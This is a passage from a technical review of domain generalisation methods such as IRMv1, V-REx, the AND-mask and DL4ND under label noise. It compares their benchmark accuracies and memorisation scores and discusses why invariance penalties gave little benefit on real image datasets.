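| Mixup | 83.6 / 75.2 | 75.5 / 71.9 | 63.9 / 57.5 | 53.2 / 51.3 |
| GroupDRO | 82.4 / 74.7 | 75.1 / 71.2 | 61.3 / 54.1 | 51.8 / 50.6 |
| V-REx | 81.4 / 73.5 | 75.0 / 71.8 | 60.6 / 53.0 | 48.3 / 48.9 |
| IRMv1 | 80.4 / 71.0 | 74.6 / 70.3 | 61.2 / 53.9 | 48.3 / 44.4 |

IRMv1 did worse than ERM in all eight comparisons. V-REx did better than ERM only once, by 0.4 points. Mixup had the best or joint-best result every time, although its objective does not penalise differences between environments.

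Most of IRMv1's deficit on PACS comes from sketches. At 25% noise, it reached 56.4% accuracy on them, compared with 69.3% for ERM, but it was 2.6 points ahead of ERM on photos. Sketches look least like the other three styles, so a rule that holds in every environment ought to help most there.

Qiao and Low also tested their four further methods on PACS. At 25% noise, Fish came first with 77.0% and CORAL second with 75.9%, although both had done slightly worse than ERM on Coloured MNIST. IB-IRM, one of the best methods on Coloured MNIST, came last with 67.8%. Across all nine methods, the rank correlation between the two datasets is −0.85 (own calculation). The nine methods are not independent, and several differ by less than the variation between runs, but success on Coloured MNIST is still a poor guide to success on PACS.

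### Whether the penalties reduced memorisation

Qiao and Low conclude that robustness to label noise does not necessarily lead to better performance on real data. That would be evidence against the fifth premise only if the penalties had made the networks more robust in these tests. The paper's appendix gives noise memorisation scores, in per cent, for Waterbirds+ and Waterbirds.

| Method | Waterbirds+, 10% noise | 25% noise | Waterbirds, 10% noise | 25% noise |
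|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.3 ± 3.8 | 35.1 ± 0.7 | 33.4 ± 0.7 | 58.4 ± 5.6 |
| Mixup | 28.2 ± 3.6 | 34.6 ± 0.6 | 34.9 ± 0.9 | 57.2 ± 3.0 |
| GroupDRO | 23.4 ± 2.1 | 36.3 ± 0.6 | 32.9 ± 0.1 | 57.3 ± 3.7 |
| V-REx | 24.8 ± 4.9 | 37.8 ± 0.9 | 35.3 ± 0.9 | 48.1 ± 0.3 |
| IRMv1 | 27.3 ± 5.6 | 38.7 ± 1.8 | 30.4 ± 0.9 | 54.3 ± 4.7 |

On Waterbirds+ at 25% noise, IRMv1 and V-REx had higher scores than ERM. At 10% noise their scores were slightly lower than ERM's, but the differences were much smaller than the standard errors. So the two methods showed hardly any robustness that could have improved accuracy. The fourth premise failed, and the fifth was not tested.

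On Waterbirds at 25% noise, by contrast, V-REx had a memorisation score 10 points below ERM's, but its worst-group accuracy was also lower, at 46.8% compared with 48.8%. At 10% noise, IRMv1 also had a lower memorisation score and lower accuracy than ERM. These two cases fit Qiao and Low's reading that less memorisation brought no benefit, but they are weak evidence because the accuracies in the first are at chance level and ERM already trained on balanced groups in both.

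As on Coloured MNIST, the score also counts ordinary mistakes. A network that guesses at random between two classes scores 50% without memorising anything, so a score of 48.1% does not show how much V-REx memorised. Qiao and Low published no scores for the other datasets with real images or text, so it is unknown whether the penalties reduced memorisation on PACS or OfficeHome, where the accuracies are the most reliable.

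### Why the advantage disappeared

#### Pretraining and early stopping

Qiao and Low think the small differences between methods are due more to pretraining than to a failure to extract the invariant features. A pretrained network needs fewer steps to learn the task, so it can reach good accuracy before it has memorised many labels. Early stopping then selects a network from that stage. If ERM memorises little, a penalty on memorisation has little to prevent. Consistent with this, ERM's memorisation score on Waterbirds+ at 25% noise is 35%, less than half its score on Coloured MNIST.

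Early stopping can't explain the results on PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, because Qiao and Low didn't use it there. Pretraining also seems to delay memorisation rather than prevent it. Lu and Wang tracked a ResNet-50 as it trained on PACS with 25% noise. It fitted more and more of the wrong labels, and its accuracy in the unseen environment gradually fell. So there was memorisation on PACS for an invariance penalty to prevent.

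Lu and Wang also give some limited evidence for the fifth premise that does not depend on the penalties. They attached simple classifiers to several layers of a trained network and combined their predictions. When they trained these classifiers on all the noisy labels, the classifiers reproduced 10% of the wrong labels and reached 83.2% accuracy in the unseen environment. When they discarded the labels they considered unreliable and kept those images as unlabelled data, the share of wrong labels reproduced fell to 8% and accuracy rose to 85.2%. The second procedure also blends images and uses the network's own predictions as labels, so the gain may not come from reduced memorisation alone.

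#### Spurious features that are hard to learn

Theorem 4.2 predicts that ERM will do poorly when the spurious feature is easier to use, which may not be the case in CelebA. For the datasets with several styles or locations, Qiao and Low add that each environment has its own misleading features. Learning all of them may be harder than learning the features the environments share, so even ERM would favour the invariant features. They offer this as a hypothesis and did not test it.

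That cannot be the whole explanation for CelebA+. Without label noise, ERM had an average accuracy of 91.9% on CelebA+ but a worst-group accuracy of only 71.7%, a gap of about 20 points, compared with about 9 on Waterbirds+. Either the network relied on gender to some extent or it had too few blond men to learn from, and a better method could help in both cases.

On Coloured MNIST, the spurious feature's correlation with the label reverses in the test environment, so relying on the feature is worse than ignoring it. On PACS or OfficeHome, a misleading feature from the training environments is often absent from the test environment. A network that partly relied on it loses some useful information, but the missing feature doesn't push it towards the wrong class.

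#### Environments that are too alike

An invariance penalty can detect a spurious feature only if the feature's reliability differs between environments. The difference is 10 percentage points on Coloured MNIST. Qiao and Low report a difference of less than 2 points on Waterbirds+ and CelebA+, but their group counts give about 3.2 points on Waterbirds+ and about 0.6 points on CelebA+ (own arithmetic). On Waterbirds+, the background predicts the label correctly for 96.6% of the birds in one environment and 93.4% in the other.

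The IRMv1 penalty grows roughly with the square of this difference. At λ = 1,000, the total penalty for a model that uses only the spurious feature is 15 on Coloured MNIST, 4.4 on Waterbirds+ and about 0.2 on CelebA+. Label noise reduces the penalty further, because random errors pull the two environments' figures closer together. On Waterbirds+ it falls to 1.1 at 10% noise and to 0.1 at 25% (own calculation). On the synthetic Coloured MNIST, by contrast, it stays at 15 as noise increases if colour follows the noisy label, as it probably did in Qiao and Low's experiment.

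This is the best explanation of IRMv1's effect on spurious features in Waterbirds+ and CelebA+. It does not apply to the versions with four environments, where the background is always right in two environments and always wrong in the other two, so the difference is as large as possible.

The hyperparameter search may have contributed to the results in all of these tests. Qiao and Low note that their GroupDRO results on Waterbirds and CelebA are much lower than those of Sagawa and colleagues, and take this as a sign that the search missed good settings. It could also have missed good settings for the penalties, which depend heavily on λ and on when the full penalty starts.

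### Later tests

Lu and Wang reran the existing methods at 25% noise. They selected networks on held-out training data, as one must in practice. They also added a dataset of skin lesions, with patients' age groups as the environments. Their comparison includes ERM++, which keeps the ERM objective but improves the training procedure. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | Skin lesions |
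|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.7 | 77.4 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
| IRMv1 | 77.1 | 76.4 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| V-REx | 77.5 | 77.6 | 59.8 | 65.3 |
| ERM++ | 82.4 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 67.2 |

On PACS, both penalties did slightly better than ERM this time, but by less than the typical variation between runs. On OfficeHome and the skin-lesion data, both did worse than ERM. ERM++, which improves ordinary training, gained more than 5 points over ERM on PACS and OfficeHome, far more than either penalty.

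Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization*, took their comparison figures for PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome from Qiao and Low, so those figures are not a second test. They also report results for two datasets that Qiao and Low did not use: SVIRO, which consists of synthetic pictures of car interiors, and 15 classes from DomainNet, which shows common objects in six styles. At 25% noise, ERM reached 77.9% on SVIRO and 65.0% on DomainNet, while V-REx reached 73.6% and 64.9%. IRMv1 averaged 62.7 ± 14.7% and 37.6 ± 15.5%. Spreads this large suggest that some of its runs failed almost completely.

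IRMv1 succeeded on real text in one recent study, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used short biographies labelled with the person's profession. They paired a typically male profession with a typically female one and selected the biographies so that gender matched the typical pattern for 99% of people in one environment and 80% in the other. In the test data, everyone's gender was the one typical of the other profession. They also added 25% label noise. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, accuracy was 43.4% with ERM and 78.8% with IRMv1, and IRMv1 was more accurate for every pair.

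IRMv1 improved accuracy most where the professions were hard to tell apart. Accuracy rose from 28.3% to 72.3% for the five most similar pairs, such as physician and nurse, and from 58.4% to 85.3% for the five least similar. ERM relied more on gender when the text offered fewer other clues. Further tests used reviews and plot summaries, either with misleading words inserted or in skewed samples. As label noise increased, ERM's accuracy fell sharply, while IRMv1's hardly changed.

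These results support the explanation based on the environments, because the reliability of gender differs by 19 points, six times as much as the reliability of the background on Waterbirds+. But the difference may not need to be large. When Grunenwald and colleagues varied it, IRMv1 often began to reject the misleading words at small differences and improved as the difference grew.

The study provides little evidence about memorisation because Grunenwald and colleagues kept DistilBERT's weights fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its 768 outputs. Such a classifier can fit arbitrary labels for roughly 1,500 examples at most. The biography tests had at least 2,000 training examples, and the tests on reviews and plot summaries had about 70,000 or more (own estimate). ERM therefore failed because it relied on the misleading feature, and IRMv1 worked as designed. A fully trained network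 could also memorise the exceptions. In Wald and colleagues' noise-free test on Waterbirds, a one-stage penalty stopped working once the model could fit every training image. Grunenwald and colleagues leave full training of the language model to future work.

They also found that a strong penalty can lower accuracy on some inputs. In a test without added label noise, they inserted the names of two actors into film reviews, one mostly into positive reviews and the other mostly into negative ones. At λ = 100, IRMv1 raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.1% when the name was misleading, but lowered it from 75.9% to 71.6% on reviews without an inserted name. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the feature's correlation with the label reverses after training. If new environments lack the feature, as may be common on PACS and OfficeHome, the penalty can reduce accuracy even when it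 succeeds in making the model rely less on that feature.

Research on label noise in unseen environments has continued, for example with the benchmark in *Noise-Aware Generalization* (2025). But as of October 2026, there seems to be no published test of IRMv1 or V-REx under label noise that uses a newer image network with all its weights trained, such as a vision transformer or CLIP's image encoder. Such networks start with better features than ResNet-50, which should help ERM as well, and they have more capacity to memorise wrong labels if trained for long enough.

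## Comparing examples across environments to find wrong labels

IRMv1 and V-REx reduce each environment to one number, which doesn't show which image or weight makes two environments differ. Other methods also compare environments, but in finer detail. Some compare the environments' gradients weight by weight, and one compares single images with images from other environments and replaces the labels that do not fit.

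### Updating only the weights on which environments agree

Averaging gradients keeps every environment's contribution, even if no other environment supports it. Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, argue that this encourages memorisation. Their alternative, the AND-mask, computes the gradient in each of *d* environments and updates a weight only if enough of the gradients have the same sign. For weight *j*, the mask is

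$$[m_\tau]_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Big|\sum_{e} \operatorname{sign}\big([\nabla R_e]_j\big)\Big| \ge \tau d \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and training multiplies the average gradient by it. At a threshold of τ = 1, all environments must agree, and at τ = 0 the method is ordinary averaging.

If a network has memorised equally many wrong labels in two environments, the losses are equal, so V-REx takes an ordinary ERM step. To memorise one more mislabelled 7 in the first environment, the network has to change a weight that responds to that image's stray pixel. In the second environment, that pixel doesn't distinguish any image, so the weight's gradient there is unrelated to its gradient in the first. If the signs differ, the mask blocks the change. The gradient for a weight that represents digit shape has the same sign in both environments, so that weight trains as usual.

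With only two environments, however, unrelated gradients have the same sign half of the time, so the mask slows memorisation without stopping it. At τ = 1, 25% of unrelated gradients pass the mask with three environments and 0.003% with 16 (own arithmetic). Parascandolo and colleagues prove a general version of this for purely random gradients. As the number of environments *d* grows, the expected squared length of an ordinary step shrinks in proportion to 1/*d*, but that of a masked step shrinks exponentially.

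#### Treating every image as an environment

One way to get many environments is to treat every image as its own environment. Parascandolo and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, in batches of 80. When they replaced all the labels with random ones, an ordinary network memorised them, but a slightly higher mask threshold prevented this. With the original labels, the network learned and generalised with or without the mask.

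They then randomised only 25% of the labels. The ordinary network memorised the wrong labels, and its test accuracy peaked early and then declined. With the mask, test accuracy rose slowly but steadily, and the network reproduced the wrong labels less often than chance because it predicted the true classes instead. The best threshold was 0.2, which requires at least 48 of the 80 gradients to have the same sign. About 9% of weights with random gradient signs would pass this test (own arithmetic).

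The CIFAR-10 result is more direct evidence against memorisation than the Coloured MNIST results for IRMv1 and V-REx, because CIFAR-10 has no misleading colour to confound the measurement. But CIFAR-10 also has no environments, so the result doesn't show whether comparing environments helps.

A high threshold can also block useful features. Parascandolo and colleagues warn that if some images labelled "cow" contain no cow, their method might start to discard cow features. In a two-class task with noise rate η, a share 1 − η of the images push a shape weight one way and the rest push it the other way, so the net agreement is 1 − 2η. At 25% noise this is 0.5, and any higher threshold blocks shape. If colour agrees with 85% of the noisy labels, as in the original Coloured MNIST, its net agreement is 0.7, so a threshold between 0.5 and 0.7 would block shape and let colour through (own arithmetic).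 Treating every image as its own environment prevents the method from using the fact that colour's reliability changes between the original environments.

#### Comparison with the invariance penalties

Parascandolo and colleagues also compared the AND-mask with IRMv1 on an artificial task without label noise. The invariant feature, a point on one of two intertwined spirals, is hard to classify. Each environment adds 32 numbers that indicate the class in a simple way that differs between environments. With 32 environments, only the AND-mask reached perfect test accuracy. Ordinary training needed 1,024 environments to switch from these numbers to the spirals.

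*SAND-mask* (Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with 16 environments. With networks chosen on data from the training environments, the AND-mask reached 88.0%, IRMv1 54.7% and ERM 45.8%. On Coloured MNIST, with networks chosen on test data, IRMv1 reached 67.7% and V-REx 67.0%, while the AND-mask reached 58.6%, hardly more than ERM's 57.8%. The likely reason, as for Fish, is that both environments at first push the network towards colour.

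Shahtalebi and colleagues point out that many weights get stuck under the AND-mask if the gradient signs rarely agree. These weights keep moving largely because of momentum, which carries them in the direction of earlier gradients. They also note that tiny gradients count as much as large ones, so a little noise can flip a sign and block a useful update. Their SAND-mask replaces the on-off mask with a gradual one that also depends on the size of the gradients. It reached 62.3% on Coloured MNIST but only 49.2% on the spirals.

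They also point out that a mask adds nothing to the loss, so training keeps lowering the loss wherever the mask allows. A mask can only block further steps, whereas V-REx can undo memorisation in the environment with the lower loss.

#### Agreement between batches

*Beyond Gradient Averaging in Parallel Optimization* (Chaubard, Eddy and Kochenderfer, 2024) also does without environments, but compares whole gradients instead of single weights. Its method, Gradient Agreement Filtering, splits a batch of 200 images in half and computes the angle between the two halves' gradients. It skips the update if the gradients are nearly perpendicular or point in opposite directions.

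On CIFAR-100, the filter raised accuracy from 20% to 39% at 60% random label noise, but by only 0.2 points without noise. On a version of the dataset labelled by people, with about 40% of the labels wrong, accuracy rose from 52.1% to 61.4%. On that version, the network fitted every training label under ordinary averaging, but only 59.6% of them with the filter. Human mistakes follow patterns more than random ones do, so this result suggests that the approach can also work when the noise is not uniform.

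The benefit shrinks as the halves get larger, because each gradient averages over more images and the two become more alike. Whole environments are far larger than 100 images, so comparing their average gradients may reveal little about individual wrong labels. The result also depends on the order of comparison when there are more than two gradients.

*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) seems to explain why disagreement is informative. In its experiment, a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% label noise memorised the wrong labels mainly between passes 10 and 30 through the data. For most of that time, the average gradients of correctly labelled and mislabelled images pointed in strongly opposite directions. This was partly because the total gradient was much smaller than either group's, so the two had to nearly cancel. The opposition also doesn't show that a single mislabelled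 image is easy to recognise.

### Why a wrong label can look like a change of style

In *Noise-Aware Generalization* (ICLR 2026), Siqi Wang, Aoming Liu and Bryan Plummer look for individual wrong labels. They start from methods that treat a high loss, or features unlike those of the rest of the class, as a sign of a wrong label. Both signs are ambiguous when the data come from several environments. In their illustration, a correctly labelled dog in an unfamiliar style has a loss of 0.67 and a mislabelled image has a loss of 0.65, although the network should learn from the first and ignore the second.

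They examined the problem on RotatedMNIST, where each environment contains digits rotated by 0, 15, 30 or 45 degrees. They switched 30% of the labels within four easily confused pairs (0 and 6, 1 and 7, 3 and 5, 4 and 9) and trained a ResNet-50 with ERM. For each class in each environment, they averaged the features of all images with that label. Some images of the same digit at another angle were as far from this average as images of a different digit. When they averaged only images with a low loss early in training, the distances for the same digit separated from those for different digits.

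Discarding every doubtful image could remove examples that a classifier needs, though it would be simpler. The researchers fitted a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on the examples closest to it. More than 20% of those examples came from the region where the distances overlapped.

### How DL4ND relabels images

Their method, Domain Labels for Noise Detection (DL4ND), has five steps:

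1. Train the network briefly with ERM or another domain generalisation method. This warm-up relies on a finding that Wang, Liu and Plummer take from *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020), that wrong labels have little effect early in training.
2. Divide the images into a low-loss and a high-loss group by fitting two overlapping bell curves to the losses. The low-loss images keep their labels.
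3. For each class *c* in each environment *e*, average the features of the low-loss images. Call this average $\bar g_{c,e}$.
4. Compare each high-loss image with the averages from all *other* environments, and give it the class of the nearest one.
5. Continue training with the new labels.

For an image $x$ from environment *e*, with features $f(x)$ and cosine distance *D*, the new label is

$$\hat y = \arg\min_{c} \ \min_{e' \ne e} \ D\big(f(x),\, \bar g_{c,e'}\big)$$

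The new label can be the same as the old one, so a correct image in an unfamiliar style need not lose its label.

Comparing an image with examples from other environments is meant to rule out chance resemblances. A photo wrongly labelled "lion" may resemble the average lion photo simply because both are tan. Sketches of lions don't have this colour, so if the photo still resembles them, the likeness must come from the animal's shape. V-REx checks whether the average losses in two environments match, whereas DL4ND uses other environments to check the label of a single image. Because DL4ND doesn't require equal losses, extra labelling errors in one environment don't by themselves count against the correct rule.

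After DL4ND relabelled RotatedMNIST, 98.1% of the labels were correct. A baseline that averaged all images and compared them only within their own environment reached 75.7%. This is no better than leaving the labels unchanged, since about 76% are correct at the start if 30% of the labels are wrong for eight of the ten digits (own arithmetic). Accuracy in the unseen environment was 87.9% with the baseline and 97.8% with DL4ND. Wrong labels had harmed prediction in new environments, as the fifth premise requires. But DL4ND corrects the labels, so the result doesn't show what happens when a network doesn't memorise the wrong ones.

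### Results on seven datasets

Wang, Liu and Plummer compared 12 existing methods and 20 combinations on seven datasets. Three of these contain real label errors: VLCS, PACS and CHAMMI-CP (microscope images of cells). The researchers added noise to the other four, RotatedMNIST, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet.

The experiments included V-REx and Fishr but not IRMv1. The table gives accuracy in per cent on new images from the training environments ("known") and on the unseen environment. SAGM and SWAD steer training towards solutions where small changes in the weights barely affect the loss.

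| Method | VLCS, known | VLCS, unseen | CHAMMI-CP, known | CHAMMI-CP, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.5 | 84.6 | 77.1 | 42.5 |
| V-REx | 89.0 | 84.4 | 74.8 | 44.8 |
| Fishr | 88.9 | 85.8 | 73.9 | 44.0 |
| DL4ND | 90.5 | 86.8 | 74.6 | 46.0 |
| V-REx with DL4ND | 91.2 | 87.0 | 75.3 | 46.7 |
| SAGM and SWAD | 91.4 | 87.7 | 78.3 | 41.5 |
| SAGM and SWAD with DL4ND | 91.9 | 88.6 | 76.6 | 47.3 |

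V-REx matched ERM on VLCS. On CHAMMI-CP, it scored 2.3 points higher than ERM in the unseen environment and 2.3 points lower in the known ones. DL4ND did better than V-REx in the unseen environment on both datasets, and adding V-REx to DL4ND improved its score by less than one point. The published results don't include error margins, so differences this small are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

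VLCS is a hard case for V-REx because the amount of noise varies so much between its four datasets. By the researchers' count, about 0.1% of images are noisy in Caltech, 14% in VOC2007, 43% in SUN09 and 60% in LabelMe (percentages calculated for this report). Many of the noisy labels are incomplete rather than wrong, such as "person" for a street scene that also contains a car.

The same counts show a weakness of selecting images by how well the network's predictions match their labels. UNICON, an existing method for noisy labels, took most of the images it selected as clean from LabelMe, the noisiest of the four collections. Adding UNICON to SAGM and SWAD reduced accuracy on the unseen environment from 87.7% to 82.8%. Selecting equal shares from each environment raised it to 86.8%.

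The next table shows accuracy in the unseen environment when DL4ND is added to SAGM or to ERM++, the improved form of ordinary training. The added noise switches labels between easily confused classes.

| Dataset and noise | SAGM | SAGM with DL4ND | ERM++ | ERM++ with DL4ND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, real errors | 85.3 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 90.1 |
| OfficeHome, 20% | 64.0 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 68.6 |
| OfficeHome, 40% | 52.0 | 55.0 | 52.3 | 56.4 |
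| TerraIncognita, 20% | 40.4 | 43.5 | 45.0 | 43.2 |
| TerraIncognita, 40% | 30.9 | 32.8 | 30.6 | 37.5 |
| DomainNet, 40% | 26.9 | 35.6 | 28.9 | 36.2 |

DL4ND helped in eleven of the twelve comparisons, and usually helped more at higher noise rates. With 60% uniform noise on OfficeHome, it added between 9 and 12 points to each of three methods. These gains are much larger than any that IRMv1 or V-REx achieved over ERM on real images.

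It is less certain that these gains come from comparing images across environments. On TerraIncognita with 40% noise, comparing across environments made 74.3% of the new labels correct, against 64.3% for comparing within the same environment. On VLCS, comparing across environments also improved accuracy in the unseen environment by about one point. On CHAMMI-CP, however, comparing within the same environment gave higher accuracy in the unseen environment (49.0% against 47.3% with SAGM and SWAD, and 47.3% against 44.3% with ERM++). CHAMMI-CP's environments are repeats of the same laboratory experiment, so they may be too alike to provide an independent check.

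DL4ND's performance also depends on the length of the warm-up. On PACS with SAGM, warm-ups of 600 and 1,000 steps worked well, but with a warm-up of 300 steps the method did not help in the unseen environment.

### When agreement supports the wrong label

Errors that all environments share don't harm DL4ND as long as they are a minority. On RotatedMNIST, the same pairs of digits were confused at every angle, but most images of each digit had the right label, so the low-loss averages were reliable. However, most annotators in every environment mistake the crossed 7s for 2s, so the network would learn to call them 2s during the warm-up. The wrong labels would then have a low loss and stay, while the few correct ones would have a high loss. The nearest average from another environment would probably be that of the 2s, so DL4ND would change the correct labels to 2 as well. The AND-mask would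 also fail, because the gradients in every environment support the mistake. IRMv1 and V-REx don't correct this error either, but they leave the correct labels in the data.

On Coloured MNIST, DL4ND could replace correct labels on rare examples with wrong ones. If colour follows the noisy label, as in the original dataset, and the network has learned only colour by the end of the warm-up, the 15% of images whose colour contradicts their label would have a high loss. Class averages from the other environment would also differ only in colour, so DL4ND would give each of these images the label that its colour indicates. Three quarters of the labels it replaced would have been correct. The share of correct labels would fall from 75% to 67.5%, and every label would match its image's colour (own arithmetic). With the original labels, IRMv1 and V-REx would penalise the colour rule. Wang, Liu and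 Plummer did not test DL4ND on Coloured MNIST or on any other dataset built around a known spurious feature.

Small classes are also at risk. SUN09 has only 21 images of birds, and the researchers count 12 of them as noisy, so an average over the low-loss bird images rests on very few examples. With three training environments, as on VLCS, the average from the third collection might be closer to a given bird, but with only two there is no other average to compare it with.
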